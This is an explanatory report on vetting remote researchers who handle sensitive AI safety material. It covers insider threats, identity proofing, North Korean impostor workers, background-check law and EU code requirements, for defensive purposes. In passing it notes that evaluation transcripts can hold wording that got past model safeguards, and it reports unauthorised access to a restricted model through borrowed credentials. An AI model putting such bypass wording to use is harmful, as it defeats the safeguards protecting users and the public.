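# Vetting remote researchers for security-sensitive AI safety work

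## What counts as sensitive work, and what vetting is meant to establish

Vetting means gathering and judging evidence about a person before and during their access to something an organisation has to protect. Governments have long vetted people who handle military and diplomatic secrets. AI safety, the field that works on keeping AI systems from doing serious harm, now involves secrets too. Companies, government institutes and independent testing groups hold these secrets, but many of the people able to do the research live far away. An organisation that wants their help has to decide how far to trust people its staff rarely or never meet.

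In this report, a remote researcher is anyone who does research for an organisation from outside its premises, on whatever terms. Sensitive material means models, code, research methods or findings whose disclosure or misuse could cause serious harm.

### The material

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model. RAND, an American research organisation, called them the "crown jewels" of an AI company in its 2024 report on protecting them. A thief can run the stolen model at once and retrain it for other purposes without paying for any research. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the harm would resemble that of a model whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, but potentially without any of the safeguards. Thieves also have no reputation or business to lose. Few remote researchers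 need a copy, since most can send questions to a model while the weights stay on the company's servers.

That lesser form of access still matters when the model is unreleased. Its developer may not have finished testing it or building its safeguards, and somebody with a login could use it in, say, a cyberattack. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports, drawing on more than two dozen sources, that staff at the two companies think some of their models are too dangerous to release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) treats such models both as targets for theft and as tools that increase the damage a malicious employee can do.

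Training methods are harder to secure. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) studied what it would take to protect the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. These techniques are valuable because they reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance, which halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Some of the most valuable ideas are also short, and experts at the study's workshop thought that one on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A stolen method can improve every model its new owner later trains, whereas stolen weights yield one model. However, the new owner needs computing power, data and engineers to use the method, or a buyer who has them. People disagree about whether the spread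 of a general method leaves the world worse off, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't take a side.

Developers and institutes also test whether models can help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers. The unredacted results can contain the questions, the model's answers and the wording that got past its safeguards. They may be more useful to an attacker than the model alone, because graders have marked which answers were right. A redacted version keeps the scores and the general character of the exchange and cuts the procedures. Some of the danger also applies to other systems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that prompting techniques and other additions that take few resources could let small teams get more out of models that anyone can download.

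Unpatched flaws in a model's safeguards or the software around it are dangerous mainly until someone fixes them. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), a research agenda based on interviews with industry and government experts, notes that a vulnerability found today may be irrelevant within months. Incident records, which describe break-ins, near misses and misbehaving models, stay sensitive for longer. They can expose both a company's defences and its proprietary details. Gekker and colleagues want companies to share far more of these records, and they want strong protection for any shared store because a leak could destroy the trust that makes companies willing to report.

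Much AI safety research is not sensitive because it uses only public material. This includes theoretical work, policy analysis, experiments on openly downloadable models and tests of released products. If a researcher can answer a question with a public model instead of a restricted one, most of the need for vetting goes away.

### The people and their legal ties

British and New Zealand security agencies draw the circle of people who might cause harm from inside quite wide. CPNI's *Reducing Insider Risk*, older guidance from the British government's protective-security centre, includes contractors and business partners. NZSIS's *Secure your team*, from New Zealand's security intelligence service, adds the supply chain and everyone whose access has ended. Remote researchers in AI safety come in roughly six kinds, and what binds them to the organisation varies a lot:

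- **Employees** who work from home or abroad have an employment contract, and in many countries the law adds duties of loyalty and confidentiality. The employer usually supplies the laptop and can discipline or dismiss.
- **Contractors** sell a defined piece of work. Some do so through an agency, which is then their actual employer.
- **Fellows** receive a stipend and a mentor for a few months. Their agreement is often with the training programme, even when the mentor works at an AI company.
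- **Grantees** have an agreement with a funder about how to spend money. It may contain nothing about secrets.
- **Outside evaluators** work for a separate body that tests models. The developer has a contract with that body, and the individual tester answers to it, so the developer depends on someone else's vetting. In April 2026 members of a private online forum reportedly reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos model through the credentials of a member who worked for an evaluation contractor, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).
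- **Informal collaborators** comment on drafts, suggest experiments or join a shared chat channel. Many have signed nothing.

An organisation can dismiss an employee and sue a contractor, but it can do little more than end contact with an informal collaborator in another country.

### Four ways an insider does harm

The meaning of "insider" has changed, which can confuse readers of older guidance. CPNI used the word for a person who exploits legitimate access or intends to. Its successor, the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), uses it in *Insider Risk Mitigation Digital Learning* for anyone who has, or once had, authorised access or inside knowledge. The broader sense is more useful here. An insider is a person an organisation has given legitimate access, and insider risk is the chance that such a person causes harm intentionally, under pressure or through carelessness.

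An impostor is not the person named on the application. Gekker and colleagues cite the North Korean operatives who took American IT jobs under stolen identities. An impostor may do the work well and want only the wages, but the organisation does not know whom it has let in.

An infiltrator applies under a real name, with real qualifications, in order to steal. NZSIS calls this a "seeded" insider and gives the example of an agent a foreign state places in an organisation. Checks on the infiltrator's passport and degree find no problem, because both are genuine.

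Other people join honestly and betray the organization later. Some act on their own initiative, out of grievance or conviction, some take money, and some give in to threats, for instance against their family. NZSIS distinguishes these coerced insiders from those who act for gain, since the remedies differ. A coerced researcher needs a safe way to report the threat, which a researcher who is selling secrets will not use.

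Careless insiders mean no harm. NZSIS includes in this group people tricked by an outsider, people who unknowingly follow a procedure incorrectly, and people who knowingly break a rule to get a job done. Its example of the last is someone who emails sensitive information to a personal account to finish a task at home, a temptation remote researchers face every working day.

NZSIS says unintentional acts are more common than deliberate ones. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper that applies lessons from personnel security to untrustworthy AI systems, reports that most known human insiders turned after joining and that deliberate infiltration was rarer. If that holds for AI safety, a check at hiring addresses the two rarer problems but mostly misses unintentional acts and people who turn after joining.

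That conclusion warrants caution. The counts cover only known cases, so they leave out infiltrators good enough to avoid detection. Remote hiring may also raise the share of impostors, because an impostor who never has to appear in person runs less risk. And frequency is a poor guide to damage. Martin and Mercer think the insiders with the most potential for harm are those recruited and directed by a capable outside power, such as a hostile state.

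### Five questions inside the word "trust"

Martin and Mercer describe a widely accepted model, used in personnel security, that divides trustworthiness into four parts: benign intentions towards you, general integrity, competence, and consistency in keeping promises. The model suits a colleague in the same office, but it assumes you know who the person is, which is the first thing to become uncertain when someone works remotely. It also covers only the person's own qualities, and a threat to someone's children can override all four.

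For remote researchers, it seems better to ask five separate questions. For each question, the table shows what ordinary office contact contributes without any formal checks, and what remains without that contact.

| Question | What office contact adds | What is left at a distance |
|---|---|---|
| **Identity:** does this person exist, and is this the one who applied? | The same face arrives every day and answers to the same name | Documents and a face on a screen, both open to forgery |
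| **Competence:** can this person do the work and handle the material properly? | Colleagues watch the person reason aloud and recover from mistakes | Most of it: code, drafts, calls |
| **Discretion:** will this person keep quiet and follow the rules when that is dull or inconvenient? | Colleagues hear the gossip about former employers and notice the unlocked screen | Conduct in shared channels, and any lapse that comes to light |
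| **Loyalty:** is this person working for the organisation's ends, or for someone else's? | A slow impression of grievances, enthusiasms and outside ties | Stated views and past conduct |
| **Exposure to pressure:** could someone buy or force this person's help? | Colleagues may notice a change in mood, habits or money | Little beyond what the person volunteers |

A good answer to one question does not guarantee a good answer to the next. A brilliant researcher may be unable to resist telling friends about an unpublished result. Someone loyal to the goal of safe AI may decide, because of that loyalty, that the public should see a confidential document. Whoever was in the right, the dispute reported in *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* (Riley, 2026) illustrates that expertise in safety does not settle whether someone is discreet.

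Competence is the easiest quality to judge remotely. This creates a slight security risk, because a manager who has seen six months of good code can easily assume that the other vetting questions are settled. Exposure to pressure is the hardest quality to judge in any setting, because people hide debts and threats even from colleagues they sit beside. Gekker and colleagues argue that ordinary commercial background checks cannot detect vulnerability to blackmail, troubling contacts with foreign intelligence services or susceptibility to coercion.

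How much an organisation loses when nobody shares an office with the researcher depends on how much colleagues notice. NPSA reports that almost all the insider events studied involved someone under stress, and that signs such as hostility, withdrawal or behaviour out of character usually appeared at work beforehand. NZSIS's claim that insider threats never emerge without some early warning is too strong, because investigators who know how a story ended will find warnings in it, and NZSIS itself says that most people who show the warning signs never become a threat. In *Personnel Security Needs a Makeover*, a 2025 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Paul Martin complains that some published lists of warning behaviours appear to rest on little more than guesswork.

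Yet Martin also calls colleagues and managers often the best detectors of insider risk, and sometimes the only ones. He points out that software can catch a forbidden download but cannot detect much of what people do offline. When a researcher works remotely, the organisation can log nearly everything they do for it, because the work passes through a computer, but it sees almost nothing else of their life. Remote work therefore mainly weakens the organisation's ability to judge a researcher's discretion, loyalty and exposure to pressure, and to notice when an answer that was true at hiring has stopped being true.

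### The Nairobi researcher

An invented case makes the questions concrete. A researcher in Nairobi has posted for five years on a forum where people discuss AI safety. The posts are careful, other researchers respect them, and some have changed how people at a particular AI safety organisation think about testing models. Nobody there has ever met the author. The researcher now writes to ask for three things:

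- (a) redacted transcripts from the organisation's safety tests;
- (b) use of an unreleased model;
- (c) the unredacted results of its biological tests.

Request (a) depends mostly on whether the researcher is competent to do something worthwhile with the transcripts. Discretion matters a little, because leaked test questions can end up in later models' training data and spoil the test. If the redaction is sound, even an impostor could do only modest damage.

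All five questions apply to request (b). To establish identity, the organisation needs to know who is using the account each time, as well as who signed up. A careless researcher might lend the login to a friend, and a coerced one might run queries for somebody else. The organisation keeps some control, since it can record what the researcher asks the model and can close the account.

With (c), closing an account would not help, because the organisation cannot take back what the researcher has already read. Its logs also would not show a conversation in which the researcher passed the results on. Competence is the quality that five years of good posts show most directly, but here it also increases the risk, because a researcher who understands biology better could do more harm with the file.

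## Confirming the identity of someone hired from a distance

An organisation has to know who the Nairobi researcher is before it can judge whether they are discreet or loyal. Identity proofing means establishing that a person exists and is the one applying. The American standards agency NIST covers it in SP 800-63, its standard for digital identity. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), the current volume on proofing, is mainly for US federal agencies and the firms that check identities for them, but private organisations can choose to adopt the standard.

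### From the document to the worker

Proofing under the standard has three steps. In the first, resolution, the checker collects documents and details, such as a name, a date of birth and a passport number, until they single out one person. In the second, validation, the checker determines whether the passport is genuine and whether its details match the records of an authoritative source. In the third, verification, the checker establishes that the person presenting the passport is the person the government issued it to, often by comparing their face with the photograph.

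Identity documents are harder to validate across borders. An organisation in London has no obvious way to look up a Kenyan identity card, so it would need a firm with access to Kenyan records. A passport with a chip is easier to validate because the issuing government has cryptographically signed the data on the chip, and anyone with the right software and the government's public key can check the signature from anywhere. The organisation would still need to compare the applicant's face with the passport photo, or do something similar, to connect the passport to the applicant.

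Hiring adds a fourth step: checking that the person who passed is the person who later does the work. The standard covers part of this by linking the person whose identity was checked to a means of logging in, such as a security key. At the highest level, the checker also keeps a fingerprint, facial image or other biometric sample for later comparison. But a researcher can lend someone a security key, or log in and let someone else use the computer. The outsiders who reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos model used a contractor's credentials, which checking the contractor's passport would not have prevented.

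### The assurance levels

NIST grades identity proofing by identity assurance level (IAL) and grades the evidence as "fair", "strong" or "superior". Fair evidence comes from an issuer, such as a bank or mobile phone company, that followed formal procedures to confirm the customer's identity. Strong evidence also carries a photograph or other biometric, and its issuer is accountable to a regulator or the public. Superior evidence adds cryptographic protection, and its issuer must have enrolled the holder in an attended session.

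| Level | What the applicant supplies | Where the check can happen | What it is meant to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No proofing** | Nothing that points to a real person | Anywhere | No form of impersonation |
| **IAL1** | One piece of fair evidence or better | Online or on site, with or without staff | Automated mass sign-ups, made-up identities, use of leaked personal data |
| **IAL2** | One superior piece, two strong, or one strong and one fair | Same as IAL1 | Targeted attacks, basic forgery, stolen documents |
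| **IAL3** | Same as IAL2, plus a biometric sample | On site, with a trained agent attending | More advanced forgery, theft and deception |

Only IAL3 requires a supervised or in-person step. An applicant can reach IAL2 without dealing with a person, which may surprise an employer told that a new contractor has passed an "IAL2 check".

NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* allows the agent to attend by video even at IAL3, the highest level, if the applicant sits at a kiosk that the checking firm controls. An ordinary video call doesn't qualify, because the applicant controls the camera, the computer and the room. In principle, a London organisation could verify the identity of someone in Nairobi at this level without anyone having to fly, if a firm ran a suitable kiosk there.

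The last column of the table lists only design aims, so a buyer should ask how well a particular provider achieves them.

### Why a clean background check can be worthless

A background check looks into matters such as criminal records and past employment, starting from the identity the applicant supplies. If an applicant uses the name and papers of a man in Ohio who has a clean record, the checking firm will search that man's records and correctly report that they are clean. But the report will describe the man in Ohio, who may not know about the job, and not the person who applied.

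More background searches under the same name won't show whether the applicant is that person. An impostor would prefer to borrow an identity with no criminal record and a plausible career, so you'd expect a clean result from a competent impostor as well as from an honest applicant. The employer has to confirm the applicant's identity first, and the checking firm has to search under that confirmed identity.

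Which step can catch an impostor depends on how they got the identity. Validating the passport should expose a forgery. A stolen passport is genuine, so it passes validation, but the impostor should fail when somebody compares their face with the photo. The worst case is an owner who willingly lends their identity, because the document is real, the owner's face matches it, and the owner can even attend the interview. Only a check on who does the work afterwards has much chance of exposing this arrangement.

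### The North Korean remote workers

The largest body of public evidence on this problem concerns North Korea. Its government deploys skilled IT workers, at home and in countries including China and Russia, who take remote jobs under other people's identities and send their wages back. *Multiple Governments Issue Joint Alert on North Korean IT Workers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Baker McKenzie, reports that the US Treasury put the revenue at nearly $800 million in 2024.

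The security company CrowdStrike tracks the main group involved under the name Famous Chollima. CrowdStrike's *2025 Threat Hunting Report* (2025) covers July 2024 to June 2025, when the company investigated more than 320 incidents in which the group's operatives got jobs as remote software developers. That was 220% more than the year before, which implies roughly 100 incidents in the earlier period. The report also gives the figure as 320 companies infiltrated. Neither is a count of people, since CrowdStrike thinks each operative probably holds three or four jobs at once. Some of the rise may come from employers learning what to look for. Still, CrowdStrike (2026) later reported that the group's activity had doubled again year on year.

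CrowdStrike counted jobs obtained, while the login-software company Okta counted attempts. In *North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech*, Conant and Tilley (2025) linked more than 130 identities to over 6,500 initial interviews at more than 5,000 companies, over what CyberScoop describes as a four-year period ending in mid-2025. Around half the targets were outside the technology sector, and 27% were outside the United States. At most 10% of the candidates reached a follow-up interview. If that share applies to the interviews, at most about 650 of them led to a follow-up. Okta believes its data is a small sample of the whole scheme.

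Both counts call for some caution, partly because the two companies sell products that address the problem. Conant and Tilley also withhold part of their method to avoid alerting the people they are tracking, and they acknowledge that North Korean workers look a lot like ordinary people secretly holding several remote jobs. They say that law enforcement and targeted companies have supported their attributions. For an employer, the bigger gap is that neither count gives the share of all remote applicants who are impostors. Without that base rate, nobody can work out how likely a given suspicious applicant is to be an impostor.

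Court cases are a useful check on the vendors' numbers. HR Dive reported on two operations that US authorities detailed on 30 June 2025. Prosecutors charged four North Koreans with wire fraud and money laundering over the theft of cryptocurrency, then worth more than $900,000, from an Atlanta blockchain research firm and a Serbian cryptocurrency company. Earlier that month, the FBI had searched 21 known or suspected "laptop farms" in 14 states and seized more than 130 laptops. At a laptop farm, a helper keeps employers' computers running so that workers abroad can operate them and appear to be in the country. Investigators could therefore physically find the helpers and hardware, though a charge is not a conviction.

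The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), a joint warning that the United States and ten allies issued on 31 July 2026, describes how third parties lend their identities to North Korean workers. The third parties supply images of their own documents, and the North Korean workers then do the work. These proxies increasingly attend job interviews too, and some meet the employer in person to create a false sense of trust, so one meeting is not enough to settle the question of identity.

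### How far this reaches AI safety

Wilson Sonsini's *North Korea-Linked Schemes to Obtain Employment in U.S. Tech Companies* (2026), another law firm's advisory, reports that in many cases the North Korean workers stole data, source code or trade secrets as well as collecting wages. In a smaller number of cases, they tried to extort the company after it had dismissed them.

Conant and Tilley found that interviews at AI companies rose markedly from mid-2023. They think the workers were probably applying opportunistically as AI hiring boomed, rather than shifting effort from other sectors. Most of the applications they saw, in any industry, were for software development, so engineering and contract roles at an AI company are probably more exposed than a research fellowship, where a mentor would discuss the candidate's ideas every week. This is an inference from the job types in Okta's data,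 and nobody seems to have counted impostors among applicants for AI safety research.

Anthropic has confirmed that the problem reaches leading AI companies. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, quotes the filing the company made with the US securities regulator before its November 2026 stock-market listing. Anthropic told investors in the filing that people "seeking employment under false identities" had targeted it and that it expected more of them. This is stronger evidence than the usual warning in such filings because it describes something that has already happened. Companies have an incentive to list every conceivable risk, since investors may sue over one the company didn't disclose. The quoted statement doesn't specify how many applicants there were, who sent them, or whether any were hired.

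In its privacy policy for candidates and staff, Anthropic also tells applicants that they must supply a government identification number so it can verify their identity and right to work. A number alone would show little, because someone using another person's identity usually has that person's number. The policy explains what data the company collects and isn't a full account of its checks. Constantin reports that Anthropic told the *Financial Times* it vets personnel strictly.

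### Countermeasures and their costs

The governments behind the July 2026 alert want online work platforms to review identity documents strictly and require in-person interviews. Given what they report about proxies, an in-person interview is most useful when it leaves something to compare later. The organisation can check the passport, take a photograph with the researcher's consent, and hand over the laptop and security key at the same meeting. Under a similar NIST rule at IAL3, the checker must either issue or enrol the first means of logging in during the attended session, or compare a fresh biometric sample with the one on file.

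Checking identity in person is expensive for a small organisation. NIST requires an attended IAL3 session to have a secure room, a trained agent, biometric capture equipment and well-protected computers. A research group could pay a specialist firm for these, or settle for a less formal meeting at a conference, but somebody still has to travel. For a fellow on a three-month project, the trip and any visa might use up a noticeable part of the fellowship.

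Controlled delivery of equipment is meant to counter laptop farms. The FBI (2025) warned that helpers inside the United States, some of them unaware of what they are part of, give companies a domestic address for sending devices. A successful delivery therefore proves little more than that somebody lives at the address. Handing the machine to the person whose identity was checked ensures that the right person receives it, but it can still end up with a helper afterwards, so CrowdStrike advises employers to check what is plugged into it and to look for attempts to disguise its location. These measures assume that the employer owns the machine. Informal collaborators use their own, and an outside evaluator's laptop belongs to another organisation, so the developer would have to write such checks into a contract.

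Repeated checks address the fourth step most directly. Conant and Tilley recommend asking for government identification at several stages of recruitment and employment, and training recruiters to notice when a different person appears for the second interview. They also suggest having candidates write code while a recruiter watches, and comparing the claimed location with working hours, network connections and payroll details. The easiest repeated check is a weekly video call with a colleague who remembers the face from the first meeting. Such a call is less convincing than it was a few years ago. CrowdStrike judges it very likely that Famous Chollima's operatives use software to change their faces during live interviews, and it recommends live tests designed to expose this.

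Honest researchers may resent proving who they are every few months, and a store of passport scans and facial images is worth stealing. NIST lets a checking firm record an identity-proofing session only with notice and consent, and the firm must publish how long it keeps the video. Okta and CrowdStrike do not give figures for how many impostors each of their recommended measures catches, so an organisation on a small budget has to use its own judgement to rank them.

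Looking for warning signs takes less effort, but it can wrongly flag trustworthy people. The governments' list includes below-market rates, profiles that read like machine translation, and a bank account in another name. The Nairobi researcher might charge less than a Californian and write English as a third language, but neither fact is much evidence of dishonesty. The governments themselves treat several signs together as raising only a possibility, so the sensible response is a better identity check. Rejecting candidates on those grounds would mostly exclude people who are poor or foreign.

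Even a researcher whose identity has been verified can lose control of an account. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee*, reports that hackers impersonated prominent figures to approach American policy researchers, then tried to steal access to their cloud accounts. Researchers therefore also need to verify who is contacting them. Someone in Nairobi who gets an email that appears to come from an AI company and asks for a passport scan should confirm that the company sent it, using an address or phone number found independently.

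### What a long-standing pseudonym establishes

Suppose the Nairobi researcher's five years of posts appeared under an invented name. Under NIST's scheme, they would not count as evidence of legal identity, however many there were. Even evidence graded "fair" must bear the person's name and come from an issuer that made formal efforts to confirm it, and a forum usually requires little more than a working email address.

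The organisation can still check whether the applicant controls the forum account by sending them a random code and asking them to send it back from that account. If the code comes back, the applicant controls the account today or knows someone who does. This takes five minutes and stops a stranger from claiming another person's work. Even named profiles can be misused in this way. Okta's *The North Korean on your payroll* describes operatives misusing the LinkedIn profiles of real people. The test matters more with a pseudonym because there is no real name or photograph to contradict a false claim.

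Control of an account doesn't prove that the applicant wrote its posts. Accounts can change hands, several people can share one, and a patient deceiver can build a persona from scratch. A long video conversation about why the applicant took a certain position three years ago, and what they would change now, is better evidence of authorship. But this evidence is also weaker than it used to be. CrowdStrike cites reports from OpenAI that operatives used OpenAI's models to prepare for questions in live interviews.

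A researcher can prove their identity and still publish under a pseudonym. One trusted person at the organisation, or an outside firm, could check the researcher's face against their passport, confirm that they control the pseudonymous account, and keep their legal name from everybody else. The researcher would have to trust the organisation with this secret, which is a lot to ask of someone who uses a pseudonym because of a hostile government or employer.

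If the researcher refuses to give a legal name to anyone, sharing the redacted transcripts is still reasonable, but sharing the unreleased model is harder to justify. The organisation cannot run a background check without a name, and a contract is very hard to enforce against someone it cannot identify. Paying the researcher adds a legal risk. The governments behind the July 2026 alert warn that paying a North Korean IT worker may break the law in many countries, and an organisation that doesn't know whom it is paying cannot rule that out.

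## Private background checks and the laws that limit them

Once an organisation knows who the Nairobi researcher is, it can look into their past. Employers usually hire a firm to run the background check. The staff handbook of Human Made, a web-development company, describes a typical arrangement in which company staff collect the candidate's details and documents, then start the process with the screening firm Sterling.

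A standard commercial check typically covers only criminal records and past employment, according to Gekker and colleagues, but employers can also pay for searches of sanctions lists, credit files and public posts, and they can phone referees. Privacy and employment laws determine how far employers may go, and these laws differ a lot between the United States and Europe. Government investigators make much more thorough checks, under separate rules.

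### From the consent form to the decision

If a company in San Francisco runs a background check on a remote engineer who lives in Sacramento before hiring them, two laws govern the check. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a federal law from 1970, applies to reports that an outside firm compiles for an employer, even if they have nothing to do with credit. California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) applies to reports on a person's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life, according to Mitratech's notice to applicants, *Notice Regarding Background Investigation Pursuant to California Law*.

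Under both laws, the company must first tell the engineer in writing that it may obtain a report and get the engineer's authorisation. CalChamber's *Obtaining Investigative Consumer Reports* notes that the disclosure must be a separate document, which stops employers from burying it in a long application form. According to the law firm Seyfarth's guide *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), California also requires the company to state the legally permitted purpose of the report and provide a box the engineer can tick to request a copy.

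The screening firm then runs its searches and sends the company a report. California bars the firm from including most convictions more than seven years old, while federal law sets no time limit for convictions. If the engineer ticked the box to request a copy, they get one too. The section of the *California Code, Civil Code* published by FindLaw requires the copy to include the firm's name and contact details, so the engineer knows where to complain about a mistake.

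If something in the report makes the company want to withdraw, the FCRA requires it to first send the engineer the report and a summary of their rights, which gives them a chance to dispute it. If the company goes ahead with the rejection, it must send a second notice. Neither law lists the findings that should disqualify someone, so the company has to make that judgement itself.

Most of these duties apply only when the employer uses an outside firm. In California, though, a company whose own staff make the enquiries must still generally give the applicant copies of any public records it finds, such as convictions and court judgments. It is unclear whether the FCRA's employment rules protect independent contractors. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce the law, said in 2011 that the rules can, but some federal trial courts have disagreed.

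Employers that repeat the check every year may also have to repeat the paperwork. According to the findings of a bill from California's 2019–2020 session, reproduced by LegiPlex, state law requires disclosure and authorisation whenever an employer seeks a report without suspecting misconduct. The findings also describe part of the disclosure rule as ambiguous.

### What each search adds

The engineer in Sacramento is an easy case. Suppose the Nairobi researcher is 32, grew up in Kenya, took a four-year degree in Germany, and then spent two years at a start-up that has since closed, in a country whose courts keep paper records.

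| Search | Questions of trust it informs | When the person has lived in several countries |
|---|---|---|
| **Criminal records** | Discretion and loyalty, if the offence involved dishonesty | The firm has to search each country separately, and some have no central register |
| **Employment and education** | Competence; a false claim also counts against discretion | Universities can usually confirm a degree, but a closed employer can't confirm a job |
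| **Sanctions lists** | Loyalty | One search can cover many countries' lists, but names from other alphabets produce false matches |
| **Finances** | Exposure to pressure | Credit files rarely follow people abroad, so a recent arrival's may be almost empty |
| **Public posts** | Discretion, loyalty and some competence | The searcher may not read the language or know the local sites |
| **References** | Competence and discretion | Email reaches referees anywhere, but the employer has to confirm that they are real |

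A criminal search that finds no convictions may not have covered the countries where the person lived. The researcher has spent eight years of adult life in Kenya, four in Germany and two in the third country. A search of American court databases would come back clean without covering any of those 14 years. The employer should therefore ask the screening firm which countries and years it searched.

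In some countries, the police give a certificate only to the person it concerns. The researcher would have to apply for it and send it on, and the employer would then have to check that it is genuine. NPSA's *Employment Screening* (2023), a British guide, refers employers to separate guidance on obtaining criminal records from overseas. There may be nothing to obtain for the two years in the third country, but a payslip and a former colleague could at least establish that the researcher worked there.

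The financial check is the only search aimed mainly at whether someone could pressure the researcher. A credit file shows debts only to lenders that report them, so it misses money owed to a relative or a loan shark, as well as threats unrelated to money.

California also limits employers' use of credit reports to eight kinds of job listed in the Labor Code, according to a footnote in Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025). The employer must tell the applicant in writing which kind applies, under the provision in Counsel Stack's *California § 1785.20.5*. One of the eight covers work with trade secrets, which seems to fit a researcher who handles unreleased training methods.

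Sanctions lists name people and groups that a government restricts dealings with. Searching them is cheap and works across borders, but it finds only people a government has already identified, under names that government knows. An intelligence service that wanted to plant someone in an AI company would presumably pick a person who isn't on any list.

### European and British rules on criminal records

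In the United States, an employer mainly needs the applicant's agreement to run a background check, but in the European Union that isn't enough. Under Article 10 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an employer can handle data about criminal convictions only under the control of an official authority, or where EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. Regulators also doubt that job applicants can freely consent, since they might lose the job if they refuse. National laws differ, so a check that is lawful in one member state may be unlawful in another.

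Britain kept this approach after leaving the EU. Its Data Protection Act 2018 lists the conditions under which an organisation may use conviction data, such as preventing or detecting unlawful acts. For most jobs in England and Wales, an employer can obtain only a basic certificate, which leaves out "spent" convictions, meaning those the law disregards after a set time. An employer who gets round this by making applicants request their own police records and hand them over generally commits a crime.

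British regulators gave similar guidance under older law. An early code, summarised by Personnel Today, advised employers to ask about convictions only where they were relevant to the job and to let applicants respond to any discrepancy. *The Employment Practices Code*, published by the ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, included unsuccessful applicants and contract staff among the people whose data the law protected.

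These duties depend on where the organisation is based as well as where the applicant lives. A London organisation screening the Nairobi researcher has to follow both British data-protection law and whatever Kenyan law requires.

### What Anthropic tells applicants

Anthropic's *Employment Privacy Policy* (2025) is for people based in the United States and applies to both employees and contractors. Once Anthropic has decided to offer someone a job or engage them as a consultant, it may run one or more of three checks, depending on the role:

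- It may confirm their work history and qualifications, including by contacting referees.
- It may search for them on lists of sanctioned people and of "politically exposed persons", who hold prominent public positions and so present a higher risk of bribery.
- It may run a basic criminal-record check, where this is relevant to the role and the law permits it.

Anthropic's *Applicant and Employee Privacy Notice (UK, EU and CH)* lists the same three checks and shows how European law changes the details. Under this notice, Anthropic collects only a pass or fail result from the criminal-record check, and it gives the prevention or detection of unlawful acts as its legal ground. Where the law requires it, the company tells the applicant about any finding that could affect the offer and considers their reply.

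These checks mostly help assess a person's competence and honesty about their past. The vetting sections of the two notices list no credit check or enquiry into foreign contacts, so the listed checks reveal very little about how vulnerable someone is to pressure. However, a privacy notice describes what data a company may collect, and it doesn't show how many staff go through each check or how thorough the checks are.

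Both notices cover contractors whom Anthropic engages directly. Their coverage of other workers and collaborators is less clear. Anthropic says in the European notice that in some countries it uses an "employer of record", a firm that legally employs someone on its behalf, and that this firm is separately responsible for the worker's data. Neither notice is addressed to people based in Kenya. The scope clauses don't mention people who work for an outside evaluator or comment informally on drafts.

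Companies have reason to keep the details of their checks private, since an infiltrator could use them to prepare. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends that developers summarise their pre-hiring checks for high-risk roles in a confidential report to regulators. It also warns that even the best personnel security can't eliminate the risk from foreign agents, and quotes Anthropic's February 2026 admission that sophisticated insiders "remain out of scope" of the security standard the company then used.

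### What the EU's Code of Practice asks for

The European Commission published the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers can voluntarily follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that they can also show compliance by other means, and gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Commission starts enforcement. The code's security chapter is for developers of the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

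Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories run background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, "read or write access" to unreleased model weights. They also check anyone with that kind of access to the systems that control who can reach the weights. A company may substitute another measure that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the choice in its report to the EU's AI Office. The security commitments end once the company publishes or deletes the weights, and they don't apply to a model less capable than one anybody can download.

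The code doesn't specify which records to search, how many years to cover or what should disqualify someone. Either a criminal-record search in one country or a months-long investigation might count as a background check. Signatories also commit to "periodic personnel integrity testing", which the chapter doesn't define. It could mean staging an attempt to bribe or trick staff. If companies take the testing seriously, it might catch some people who become a security threat after joining, whom a check at hiring mostly misses.

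The screening clause protects only model weights, and someone who sends questions to a model on the company's servers isn't reading its weights. On a plain reading, the clause therefore doesn't require a signatory to run a background check before giving the Nairobi researcher all three things they asked for, including the unredacted biological results.

Outside evaluators may need deeper access, such as to a model's internal activity or a version with few safeguards. The code directs companies to provide adequate access "without prejudice to" the screening clause, so an evaluator who could reach the weights would still need a check. The code doesn't specify whether the developer or the evaluator's employer should run the check.

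### Foreign-influence checks and California's disclosure duty

Many leading AI companies are headquartered in California, so ICRAA affects how they can look for infiltrators. Lyons (2026) argued in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee* that the law in effect prevents companies from checking employees for foreign influence. Lyons is a former CIA officer who co-founded the 2430 Group, which helps American companies and universities defend themselves against economic espionage.

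A foreign-influence check is meant to establish whether someone has ties that a foreign state could use. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) lists signs that US arms-export rules already use, such as regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business or financial ties. Lyons objects that ICRAA lets applicants see the finished report, and argues that a counterintelligence assessment shouldn't go to the person it is about. The likely worry is that a real agent would learn what the company knows and how it found out.

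The law still allows a company to run these checks if it accepts that the applicant may read the report. The duties to disclose and to provide a copy don't apply when an employer already suspects the person of wrongdoing, so the law lets a company quietly investigate an engineer it thinks is copying files. A company could also have its own security staff do the research. Lyons's complaint is strongest when an outside firm routinely screens people whom nobody suspects.

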